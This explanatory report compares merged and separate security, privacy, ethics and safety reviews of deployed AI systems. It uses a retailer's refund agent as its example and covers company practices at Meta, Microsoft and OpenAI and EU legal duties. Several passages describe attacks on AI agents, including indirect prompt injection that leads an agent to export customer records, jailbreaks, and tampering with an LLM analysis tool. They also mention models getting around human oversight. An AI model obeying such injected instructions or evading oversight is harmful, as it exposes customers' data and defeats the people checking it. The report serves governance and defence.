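# Integrated versus siloed risk assessment for deployed AI systems

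## What does it mean to merge the risk reviews of an AI system?

An organisation may review an AI system for risks before releasing it and again each time the system changes. The reviewers come mainly from four fields: security, privacy, ethics (often called "responsible AI") and safety. A specialist review is an assessment by people trained in one of these fields, using that field's methods. Where an organisation runs separate reviews, each field has its own intake form, analysis and sign-off.

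Critics call separate risk reviews siloed and want a single process. In *Collaboration and the New Triad of AI Governance*, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues for integrated governance because, it says, no single function can manage AI alone. Others see a reason to keep the reviews separate. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) treats safety and security as distinct domains that need different kinds of assessment, even where they interact. The two sides disagree about which arrangement finds more problems and which does more to change what an organisation releases. The answer may depend on what the organisation merges, since it can combine the paperwork but keep the experts apart, or bring the experts together but leave their authority separate.

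Suppose a retailer plans to release a customer-service agent. An agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), an AI that produces text, to choose and take actions as well as write replies. The retailer's agent reads incoming email, looks up customer records and refunds orders. If a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent finds the order, checks the date and issues a refund.

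### What the four reviews look for

Security reviewers want to know how someone could attack the system. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes the aim of security as protecting a system, and particularly the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, from its environment. Reviewers usually start with threat modelling, in which they study the system from an attacker's point of view. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, reduces the method to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Salesforce's training page *Identify and Manage AI Agent Risks* applies the method to a customer-support agent. The reviewer draws the workflow from the customer's request to the final system update, marks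 every point where the agent interacts with people, data or other systems, and checks each point for mistakes and ways to exploit it. The output is a list of threats with a defence against each.

Penetration testing goes further because the testers attack the system, with the owner's permission. The Center for Internet Security's *Remediate Penetration Test Findings* gives three common purposes: to convince decision-makers that a weakness is real, to verify that the defences work, and to check that the organisation built the right defences. The testers deliver a written report.

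Anyone can email the retailer's agent, so an attacker can hide instructions in a message and hope that the agent obeys them, a technique called indirect prompt injection. OWASP examines a similar program that handles employees' expense claims. In one scenario, a malformed invoice tricks the program into exporting customer records and emailing them to the attacker. In another, the attacker repeatedly submits slightly altered fraudulent claims until the program treats them as normal. A security reviewer would ask whether an email could manipulate the refund process in similar ways, and whether the agent has wider access to records than the customer it is serving.

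Privacy reviewers follow the personal data. EU law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for high-risk processing of such data. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, adopted a standard form for public consultation, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). An organisation using the template divides its processing into phases and marks each one as collection, use, storage, sharing or deletion, ideally with a diagram of the data flows. It then justifies its need for each item of data, names the recipients and sets a retention period. Next it rates the risks to people's rights, adds protective measures and rates the remaining risks again. Finally it abandons the processing, consults the regulator, approves the processing, or approves it on conditions.

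The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how these concerns apply to agents in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report that is not formal guidance. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* dates the report to January 2026 and notes that companies already use agents in customer service. The ICO's main point about access is that an organisation should not give an agent access to data merely because the data might be useful later. A privacy reviewer would therefore ask the retailer why the agent needs a customer's whole purchase history to settle one refund, and how long it keeps the emails. The reviewer would also ask whether the agent might infer something sensitive, such as an illness, from past orders, and how a customer can contest an automated refusal and reach a person.

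Ethics reviewers look at effects on people and their rights, including effects that involve no attacker or misuse of data. Their usual tool is an impact assessment, a structured study of likely effects done before the decision. ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), an international standard, covers effects on individuals, groups and society. Many organisations work from a template, and *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) surveys many of these, including one from Microsoft for use before deployment. Reviewers typically go through a checklist, rate the likelihood and consequence of each harm, and record the measures they recommend. *RAI Risk Assessment*, from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, warns that the ratings can be subjective where a principle is hard to quantify, and that organisations often do the assessment only once.

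A more measurable version starts from human rights. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) builds on United Nations principles under which businesses assess, mitigate, monitor and communicate their risks to human rights. An evaluator picks tasks in which a model could plausibly harm someone's rights, designs metrics for the size of the risk, and analyses the results for each context of use. At the retailer, an ethics reviewer could test whether the agent refuses refunds more often when customers write in halting English. The reviewer would also ask whether customers know they are dealing with a machine, and who is responsible for a wrong refusal.

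Safety reviewers take the reverse view from security reviewers, since safety in Khlaaf's account means preventing a system from harming its environment. Their central method is hazard analysis. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines the probability and severity of that harm. The reviewers produce a table in which each row records a hazard's source, the event that triggers it, who it affects, the size of the risk and what would reduce it. One of Khlaaf's rows concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups, which makes it more likely to miss cancer in users with non-white skin. The reviewers recalculate the risks after each round of fixes.

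Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for analyzing hazards in systems with many interacting parts. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains, analysts first identify the losses and hazards that matter, then model who or what controls each process, then list the control actions that could be unsafe, and finally work out how each could happen. The method can reveal a hazard even when every component works as intended. Issuing a refund is a control action, so an analyst would consider cases where the retailer issues a refund it doesn't owe, never issues one it does owe, or issues one twice because the customer sent a reminder.

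Safety reviewers also test behaviour directly. In a model evaluation, they run the model on a fixed set of tasks and score the results. In red teaming, they search more freely for failures. Khlaaf points out that in cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it, whereas AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs. Khlaaf thinks this is closer to stress testing. A security reviewer and a safety reviewer could therefore both report that they had red-teamed the refund agent when they had done quite different work.

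Testing the model alone would also leave out the inbox, the customer database and the payment system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, argues that audits of models miss risks that arise from how components and surroundings interact. It searched 4,259 documents and found 58 that centre on such integration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) extends safety assessment further, to include human error, insider threats and the incentives inside an organisation.

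The fields already overlap. A DPIA includes an assessment of security risks, and the ICO expects that agents may force data protection officers and security chiefs to work together more closely. Khlaaf treats a security threat as one type of hazard, so a broad safety analysis can often include a threat model and use its results. This supports fitting one method inside another, but someone with the skills to do the threat modelling is still needed.

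### From intake to reassessment

A review begins with intake, when the team that built the system fills in a form about what the system does, what data it uses and whom it affects. Triage then determines how much review the system gets, and from whom. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) summarises a well-developed example from Canada's federal government. A project that automates decisions about people must complete a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The score puts the system on one of four levels. The lowest requires basic documentation, and the highest requires, among other things, outside peer review and a way for a human to override the system. In a process like this, a misleading answer at intake could keep the specialists from ever looking at the refund agent.

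The next step is analysis, which uses the methods of each field. Irigoyen and colleagues split it into identifying the sources of harm and then judging their likelihood and severity. Someone must then decide whether to release the system, hold it back or release it on conditions. Some reviewers have blocking power at this point, meaning the authority to stop or delay a release, and others only advise. Under the ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?*, an organisation must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, on whether the processing can go ahead. It may overrule that advice if it records its reasons. If a high risk remains after all the protective measures, however, the organisation must consult the ICO before it proceeds.

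The review continues after release, because the organisation has to monitor how the system behaves and whether the promised safeguards work. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a guide for public bodies, warns that an AI system has no "final version" to validate against. New data, a model update or a new use can create risks that the first assessment could not have covered. The retailer might replace the underlying LLM, raise the refund limit or let the agent read chat messages as well as email. Each change may call for reassessment, and if the reviews are separate, somebody has to tell the reviewers in all four fields about it.

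### What an organisation can merge

An organization can merge intake, analysis or decision while keeping the other two separate. The retailer could merge only intake, using one form and one initial sort for the refund agent, and specialists in each of the four fields would then write and sign their own report. It could merge only analysis, so that each field keeps its own form and signature but the specialists trace one suspicious email through the whole workflow together. Or it could merge only the decision, so that four forms lead to four analyses and a single executive reads all the reports and rules on the release. The specialists might then lose their power to block the release, even though their expertise is unchanged.

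Four arrangements cover most of the range:

| Arrangement | Intake and triage | Analysis | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviews | One form and one sort for each field | Each field works alone | Each field signs off |
| Shared intake | One form and one sort for all fields | Each field works alone | Separate sign-offs, or one official who weighs the reports |
| Joint team | Usually shared | Specialists from every field examine the system together | A joint recommendation, or separate sign-offs |
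| Merged review | Shared | One team or system covers all fields | One result |

Real processes do not always fit one row. Khlaaf describes risk assessments that people from policy, safety, security, engineering and law typically divide among themselves, which is close to a joint team. The UK government's toolkit lies between a joint team and a merged review. One team records every risk in one workbook under nine categories, from security and fairness to finance. But that team includes security staff, lawyers and data specialists, and the government intends the toolkit to work alongside its separate cybersecurity assessment. The University of California AI Council's *Risk Assessment Guide* likewise covers data privacy, bias, security and ethical risks together. A common vocabulary is a weaker form of merging. Cisco (2025), which sells security products, has published a single taxonomy of security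 threats and harmful content that separate teams could use without changing who does what.

Merging the analysis also means choosing a common measure of risk. In the UK government's workbook, the team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Before any weighting, a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) both score 5. The EDPB's template allows for a very severe risk to be unacceptable however rarely the organisation expects it to occur. A privacy specialist who joins a merged team may therefore have to give up that rule along with the template, unless the team allows exceptions.

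A merged review could be done entirely by software, which can now draft parts of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to LLM-based hazard analysis tools and finds hazards in the tools themselves, such as a tampered system description that skews the results. If one tool did the analysis for all four fields, such an error could affect all four.

### Detection and influence on the decision

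These arrangements should be compared separately on detection and on influence on the decision. Detection means finding a real problem before it causes harm. Influence on the decision means that the assessment changes a project's design, conditions or approval. Suppose a security reviewer discovers that a hidden instruction in an email can trigger a refund, and the retailer releases the agent anyway. The review has detected a problem but has not influenced the decision. A review can also influence a release before any reviewer has found a problem, for example if the product team expects a hard review and caps refunds at £50 before it submits the form.

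To measure what share of the real problems a review detected, a researcher needs a list of all of them, which is rarely available outside an experiment with planted faults. The review's influence is also hard to measure, because the researcher needs to know what the organisation would have released without it. A data protection impact assessment that ends in conditional approval appears to have influenced the release, but the team may have planned to meet those conditions anyway.

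An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a legally required study of the harm that a project such as a dam or a motorway may do to the environment, carried out before officials decide on the project. This report uses EIA as evidence because governments have used it for more than fifty years, long enough for researchers to examine whether it changes decisions and what happens when officials merge it with assessments of health and social effects.

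## How do AI companies organise their reviews now?

Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each publicly described how they review AI products or models before release, and each has merged a different part of the process. Meta has turned its privacy review into a single process for several kinds of risk, and AI does much of the first analysis. Microsoft uses common intake questions and a common list of risks for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), but keeps a separate development process for security. OpenAI concentrates on far fewer models, all very capable, and one internal group advises its leaders on safeguards. The companies wrote most of these accounts themselves, so any claim that a new process works better needs supporting evidence.

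### How Meta's privacy review became a Risk Review

Meta's review process grew out of a legal obligation to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. In April 2020, a federal court approved a $5 billion settlement with the company, then named Facebook, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*. PYMNTS's *Meta faces strong privacy review* lists privacy reviews of new products among the requirements that followed. Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) also announced a board committee made up solely of independent directors and an independent assessor who would report to the committee.

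The assessor, Protiviti, called the resulting programme "logical and appropriately comprehensive" but found gaps that would take substantial work to close, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. In Protiviti's experience, nearly all effective privacy programmes make product teams responsible for the daily controls on their own products. But it also saw a continuing need for independent standards and oversight, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Meta's later reforms gave product teams more responsibility, and critics have mainly asked how much independent checking remains.

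In 2024 Meta still ran a specialist privacy review. Its *Privacy Progress Update* for that year reports that the review covered an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month. A team of privacy experts from several departments assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch. Disagreements about the risks or remedies had to go to senior product and policy leaders and ultimately to the chief executive. A later technical check verified that the engineers had built the agreed protections.

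In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (*Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, with a list of risks and the requirements that address them. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements before launch. People no longer review projects by default, but they do so if a project involves new risks or the team wants more advice. NPR also found that Meta was considering automating reviews of sensitive subjects, including AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", Meta's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods.

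If the retailer worked this way, the team behind the refund agent would describe it in a questionnaire and immediately receive a list of requirements, perhaps including a deadline for deleting customers' emails. The team would work through the list, confirm that it had finished and release the agent. A security specialist might never examine the agent unless the team's answers revealed a risk that the requirements didn't cover.

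Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta mainly judges them on other things. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive, speaking anonymously, expected faster launches with less scrutiny to create more risk. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought that automated flagging could cut duplicated effort, provided that people checked the systems. None of the three supported these opinions with a count of the risks that either system had missed.

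### Meta's reply

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human experts for novel and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," but he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. He said that people write rules in advance, such as how a product must delete data, and software applies them, while anything that the software flags or the rules leave out goes to a person.

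The two accounts mostly agree about the procedure but differ over what counts as a decision. People at Meta decide on the rules, but when the system handles a project alone, nobody outside the product team considers before launch whether the rules fit that project. How much this matters depends on how often the system treats a risky project as routine and how many of those errors the audits catch. Meta has not published either figure.

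Sherman also said Meta wanted to bring the fields together because privacy, AI governance and youth protection affect one another, so a company needs to think about them as a whole. Meta was aiming for a "one-stop shop". The new process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, and Sherman expected it to expand later to accessibility, intellectual property and copyright. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, according to an internal announcement that NPR saw.

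Meta merged its reviews and automated them at about the same time, so even a careful comparison of results before and after would not easily show which change made the difference.

Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which drew on *New York Times* reporting. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, described the number as unspecified. Insiders said most of those who left had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, told employees that automation had delivered "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". AI would review low-risk updates, with people auditing them later, and people would still review products with high or novel risks.

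Meta gave its fullest public account of the merged process in March 2026, in Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. The company was turning Privacy Review into a company-wide Risk Review covering privacy, safety, security and legal requirements. Meta does tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in documents, finds the requirements that apply, and scans product proposals and code for problems. In most cases it makes the first pass, then experts check its work and concentrate on the newest and most consequential cases. Protti wrote that the programme identifies risks earlier and produces "dramatically better outcomes", but gave no figures for the risks it had found or missed.

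A newer edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update* puts the average at 1,800 items a month. That is 29% more than in 2024, although some of the growth may come from counting reviews in other fields. The system now has hundreds of reusable requirements. When a new AI product falls outside them, senior specialists make the critical decisions, and Meta turns each decision into a requirement for later projects. A specialist's decision, whether sound or mistaken, can therefore affect many products. The newer edition no longer mentions taking disputes to the chief executive, though Meta may still do so.

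The closest thing to outcome data from Meta concerns a different kind of review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) evaluates RADAR, a system that sorts proposed code changes by risk and approves some of them after automated checks. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Engineers later undid these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes caused production incidents (faults in live services) a fiftieth as often. But RADAR is supposed to select the safer changes, so they would have a better record even if the automated review caught nothing. The figures also cover faulty code in general, so they could miss privacy problems caused by code that works correctly.

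### Microsoft's shared intake and distinct security process

Microsoft has merged its reviews less. It recently rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook for developing and using AI. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the new version combines core requirements, which always apply, with requirements for particular scenarios, including agents, the most capable models, and conversations in which a user might become emotionally dependent on the AI.

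Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release from July 2025 to June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). An employee first answers a small set of factual questions, and software then routes the case to the relevant requirements. The questions are factual because the people answering them may not be experts in risk. An engineer can report that a product sends email, for instance, without knowing how dangerous that is. Microsoft has also added quality controls to check that each assessment suits the product.

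Some cases go to a second, more demanding review called Sensitive Uses. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs it for systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system decides who gets priority for healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert system in a factory might
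- restrict or undermine people's human rights, as cameras with image recognition might do to the right of assembly in a public space

The office handled more than 450 of these cases in the same twelve months, nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has received since 2019. More than 30% of the cases in those twelve months involved agents and similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers.

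A refund agent would not clearly meet any of the three criteria, since losing the price of a kettle rarely changes someone's life opportunities. Yet Microsoft sent a comparable product, Copilot Cowork, to Sensitive Uses because of what it could do as an agent. Cowork sends emails, schedules meetings and carries out other tasks in a user's work account. The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified four main risks: harmful content, inaccurate or unreliable work, indirect prompt injection, and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks the model into ignoring its safety rules.

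The product team then ran tests designed for Cowork and added protections. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission, and it cannot access data that the user can't. These protections are sensible responses to the risks that the reviewers named, but Microsoft does not say which ones the team had planned before the review, so the case is weak evidence that the review influenced the decision.

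Another of Microsoft's examples links a finding to a change more directly. Testers of the image generator MAI-Image-1 noticed that it could add children to a picture when the request only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". In response, the team made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. But the finding came from tests during the model's development, so the example shows the value of testing more than that of any way of organising reviews.

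Cowork's review covered attacks that a security team would also look for, so Microsoft's fields of review overlap. The company coordinates them through a central catalogue that tracks dozens of risks in security, privacy, psychological harm and other categories. It has also aligned the catalogue with the scale it uses to rate the severity of security flaws and harmful content. But security still has its own rulebook, the Security Development Lifecycle, which covers topics including threat modelling, access control and logging. Microsoft has added the same new threat modelling methods for agents to both rulebooks.

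Testing is more fully merged, at least for the riskiest systems. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that the AI Red Team began in 2018 by looking for security flaws and later took on other AI risks. The team now includes experts from several disciplines and works independently of the product teams, which makes it close to the joint team described earlier. It tests models and products that Microsoft classes as high risk. Product teams generally test the rest themselves, by hand, and Microsoft reviews their work when deciding whether a product is ready to launch. A product's initial classification therefore helps determine whether independent specialists ever test it.

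Microsoft also counts problems that people report after release. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Of those cases, 28% turned out not to be vulnerabilities, 21.3% involved the disclosure of information and 13% involved harm from the AI's own output. Microsoft does not match these cases to the reviews the products had passed, so a reader cannot tell whether the reviewers missed a problem, knowingly accepted it or never had a chance to see it.

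### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

OpenAI reviews its most capable models as they move towards public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages. During research, the company confines the model to a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model can reach. Staff may then use the model inside the company, where OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. In the final stage, OpenAI releases the model to outside users, with further protections against misuse and misbehaviour at scale. OpenAI requires one review before staff use the model and another before release.

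For the retailer, this would mean reviewing the refund agent before its own employees tried it on real emails. Few companies would think of that trial as a release, but the agent could already pay out money. OpenAI's earlier *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its assessment of the gravest risks to models released outside the company, but to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

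The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, makes a single group responsible for recommending the safeguards a model needs. This Safety Advisory Group brings together leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. If a model reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous capability, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing it. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

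The board committee has some blocking power and appears to have used it. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release. It cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Neither Meta nor Microsoft gives a comparable count of products delayed by its reviewers. The testimony is evidence that the committee influences when models are released, but it doesn't show what problems prompted the requests or whether the delays fixed them.

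Parts of this 2025 division of authority may be out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

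OpenAI also wants to combine its evidence about a model in one document. In September 2026 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing certain training runs. The company hopes that the documents will eventually become safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of model misbehaviour. Specialists could still work separately on a safety case, but they would have to show how their findings support one conclusion.

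Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The agreed procedures include rules on publication and resolving disputes. Meta's experience with its assessor, Protiviti, suggests that the publication rules will matter a great deal. MLex received the opening pages of Protiviti's report with whole paragraphs blacked out, including details of the evidence Protiviti had examined.

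### What the companies publish about results

No company appears to have published detection rates from before and after merging its reviews. The number of reviews is no substitute for those rates, because a company could double its reviews and find fewer problems.

Meta audits projects that its automated system approved, so it may already be able to have specialists review a random sample of them in full and report how often they found a serious risk that the system had missed. The specialists would miss some risks too, but this figure would be far more informative than a general claim of better outcomes. Microsoft could trace each confirmed case from its security response centre back to the product's review.

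The table compares the three companies on what they have merged, who can stop a release and what they publish.

| Company | Intake | Analysis | Decision | Who can block a release | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | One questionnaire for several fields | AI makes the first pass in most cases, and specialists concentrate on novel or high-impact ones | Preset requirements for routine projects, senior specialists for novel ones | Unmet requirements should stop a launch, but the product team verifies them. In 2024 disputes could reach the chief executive | Number of reviews and general claims of improvement, but no detection rates |
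| Microsoft | Shared questions for generative AI, with a further review for sensitive uses | Common risk catalogue and a joint red team for high-risk systems, but a distinct security process | No single decision for all fields in its public account | Company rules prohibit some uses. For the rest, its account of the reviews does not name who has the final say | Number of reviews, case studies and problems reported after release, but no detection rates |
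| OpenAI | A review before each stage, for its most capable models | One advisory group with leaders from different parts of the company | One recommendation, which leadership approves or rejects | Company leadership and the board's safety committee | Its rules and its terms for outside assessors, but no detection rates for its reviews |

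## Do laws and standards call for one assessment or several?

The law limits how far companies can merge their reviews, because it requires some of them. EU law can require three assessments of a single AI system. Organisations may reuse material from one assessment in another, but the legal duties remain separate.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) since 2018. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the AI Act as a product safety law that includes a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR protects rights over personal data directly. The laws also address different parties. Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer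 uses the system under its own authority. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and one company can be a provider, a deployer and a controller at once.

The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because handling refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The retailer might need a DPIA, but neither of the AI Act's assessments. If the retailer also let the agent judge whether each customer is likely to repay before offering payment in instalments, all three assessments could apply, because judging people's creditworthiness is on the list.

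### Three duties for one system

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management process for every AI system that the Act classes as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the current text in a marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The process must run throughout the AI system's life and cover known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it combines matters that a company might assign to separate safety and ethics teams. It must also consider how the Act's requirements interact. For example, a detailed explanation of a refused loan could help an honest customer contest the refusal, but it could also help a dishonest customer evade the next check.

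But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A retailer's decision to understaff its complaints desk might therefore fall outside it.

Article 27 covers more of the local circumstances. It requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe:

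- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The third duty, the DPIA, comes from Article 35 of the GDPR. The controller must complete it before processing begins and show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. A DPIA assesses data processing, whether or not it involves AI, but the rights at stake include more than privacy.

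| | Article 9 risk management | FRIA | DPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Provider | Certain deployers | Controller |
| Subject | Risks that design or information can reduce | Effects of one deployer's use on people's rights | Risks from processing personal data |
| Regulator | Market surveillance authority | Market surveillance authority, which receives the results | Data protection authority, which the controller must consult if a high risk remains |
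| Start date for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | Already applies |

The two later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed these duties by sixteen months, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Article 9 applies from 2 August 2028. A system on the market or in service before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The retailer could therefore add its credit feature in November 2027 and would not need a FRIA until it significantly changed the agent's design.

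### What an organisation may combine

The Digital Omnibus also changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. Under the original Article 27, the FRIA should "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the FRIA's obligations. According to Osborne Clarke's copy, the deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or include them in the FRIA. The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template that allows this.

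The permission applies only if the DPIA has already met the obligation in question. The retailer could reuse its account of which customers the agent affects, but a section on how long it stores emails would not cover who oversees refused loans. A FRIA also cannot replace a DPIA, because the amended Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two specific exceptions.

In January 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS, which regulates data protection in the EU's own institutions, wrote that their joint guidelines with the European Commission on the two laws were due later that year. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that the guidelines could let organisations cover the FRIA and the DPIA in one document. An organisation that needs a FRIA will most likely need a DPIA too, but many organisations need only a DPIA. The fields in the EDPB's draft DPIA template follow Article 35, as Liebermann (2026) explains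 in *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, so the template would need extra sections to cover a FRIA as well.

Providers have more freedom to combine procedures. If another EU law already requires a provider to manage risks internally, Article 9 of the AI Act lets the provider include AI risk management in that process. The Commission must publish guidance on this by 1 August 2027. Similarly, a high-risk system that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, which avoids a second cybersecurity assessment.

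The EU's rules for regulated products come closest to a merged review. A manufacturer of a medical device that contains high-risk AI follows the usual approval procedure for medical devices, and the AI requirements become part of it. If the procedure involves an outside body, that body can check both sets of requirements, provided it has shown that it has the necessary expertise in AI.

Under the European Union's amendments, an authority that protects fundamental rights can request an AI system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. The authorities must help each other, but each keeps its own powers and independence.

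### Why the data protection officer must stay independent

The clearest legal limit on merging assessments is the independence of the data protection officer. Many organisations must appoint one, for example because they monitor individuals regularly on a large scale. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to carry out tasks such as advising on a DPIA, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. The officer must report directly to the highest level of management.

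Article 38 also lets the officer take on other work only if it creates no conflict of interest. In the *X-FAB Dresden* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict may exist if the other work involves deciding the purposes and means of processing personal data. A retailer could therefore breach Article 38 if it appointed its data protection officer to head a merged review that decides what data the refund agent may use.

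The officer can still use a shared intake form and examine the agent alongside security and safety specialists, but the head of the team cannot tell the officer to agree if the others favour release. The officer's advice should also reach senior management intact, which is hard if the process produces only one combined score. Article 38 protects the officer's separate opinion but leaves the decision with the organisation.

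Legislation has also obstructed the merging of environmental assessments. The GDPR may change, since the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out a compromise text, prepared for a May meeting, for a separate set of amendments.

### Separating responsibility by role

The EU also has the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as the LLM underneath the refund agent. It calls for providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms, throughout a model's life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may follow the code or show compliance with the AI Act another way. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

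Commitment 8 of the code divides responsibility for these risks into four roles:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk, typically through a committee of the board.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks day to day. It falls to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research or product.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the risk owners and checking on them. The code suggests an executive such as a chief risk officer, who should not also run research or product development.
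- **Assurance** means giving the board, or a similar independent body, evidence that the whole process is adequate. Internal or external auditors can provide it.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment and turns it into priorities and a checklist. It concentrates on the division of roles, which it considers most in need of clarification. The company must describe the division in its safety and security framework, give the people in each role enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The report bases its advice on legal interpretation and good practice in other safety-critical industries. It does not test whether companies that divide the roles catch more problems.

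These roles do not depend on how a company divides the fields of review. A single team covering security, privacy and safety could satisfy Commitment 8 if someone independent of the product's managers monitored its work. Having four specialist teams might not be enough if they all answered to the head of product and nobody else checked them. The commitment therefore does not prevent companies from merging fields, but it counts against letting the people who build a model be the only ones who judge its risks.

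### What NIST, ISO and Canada merge

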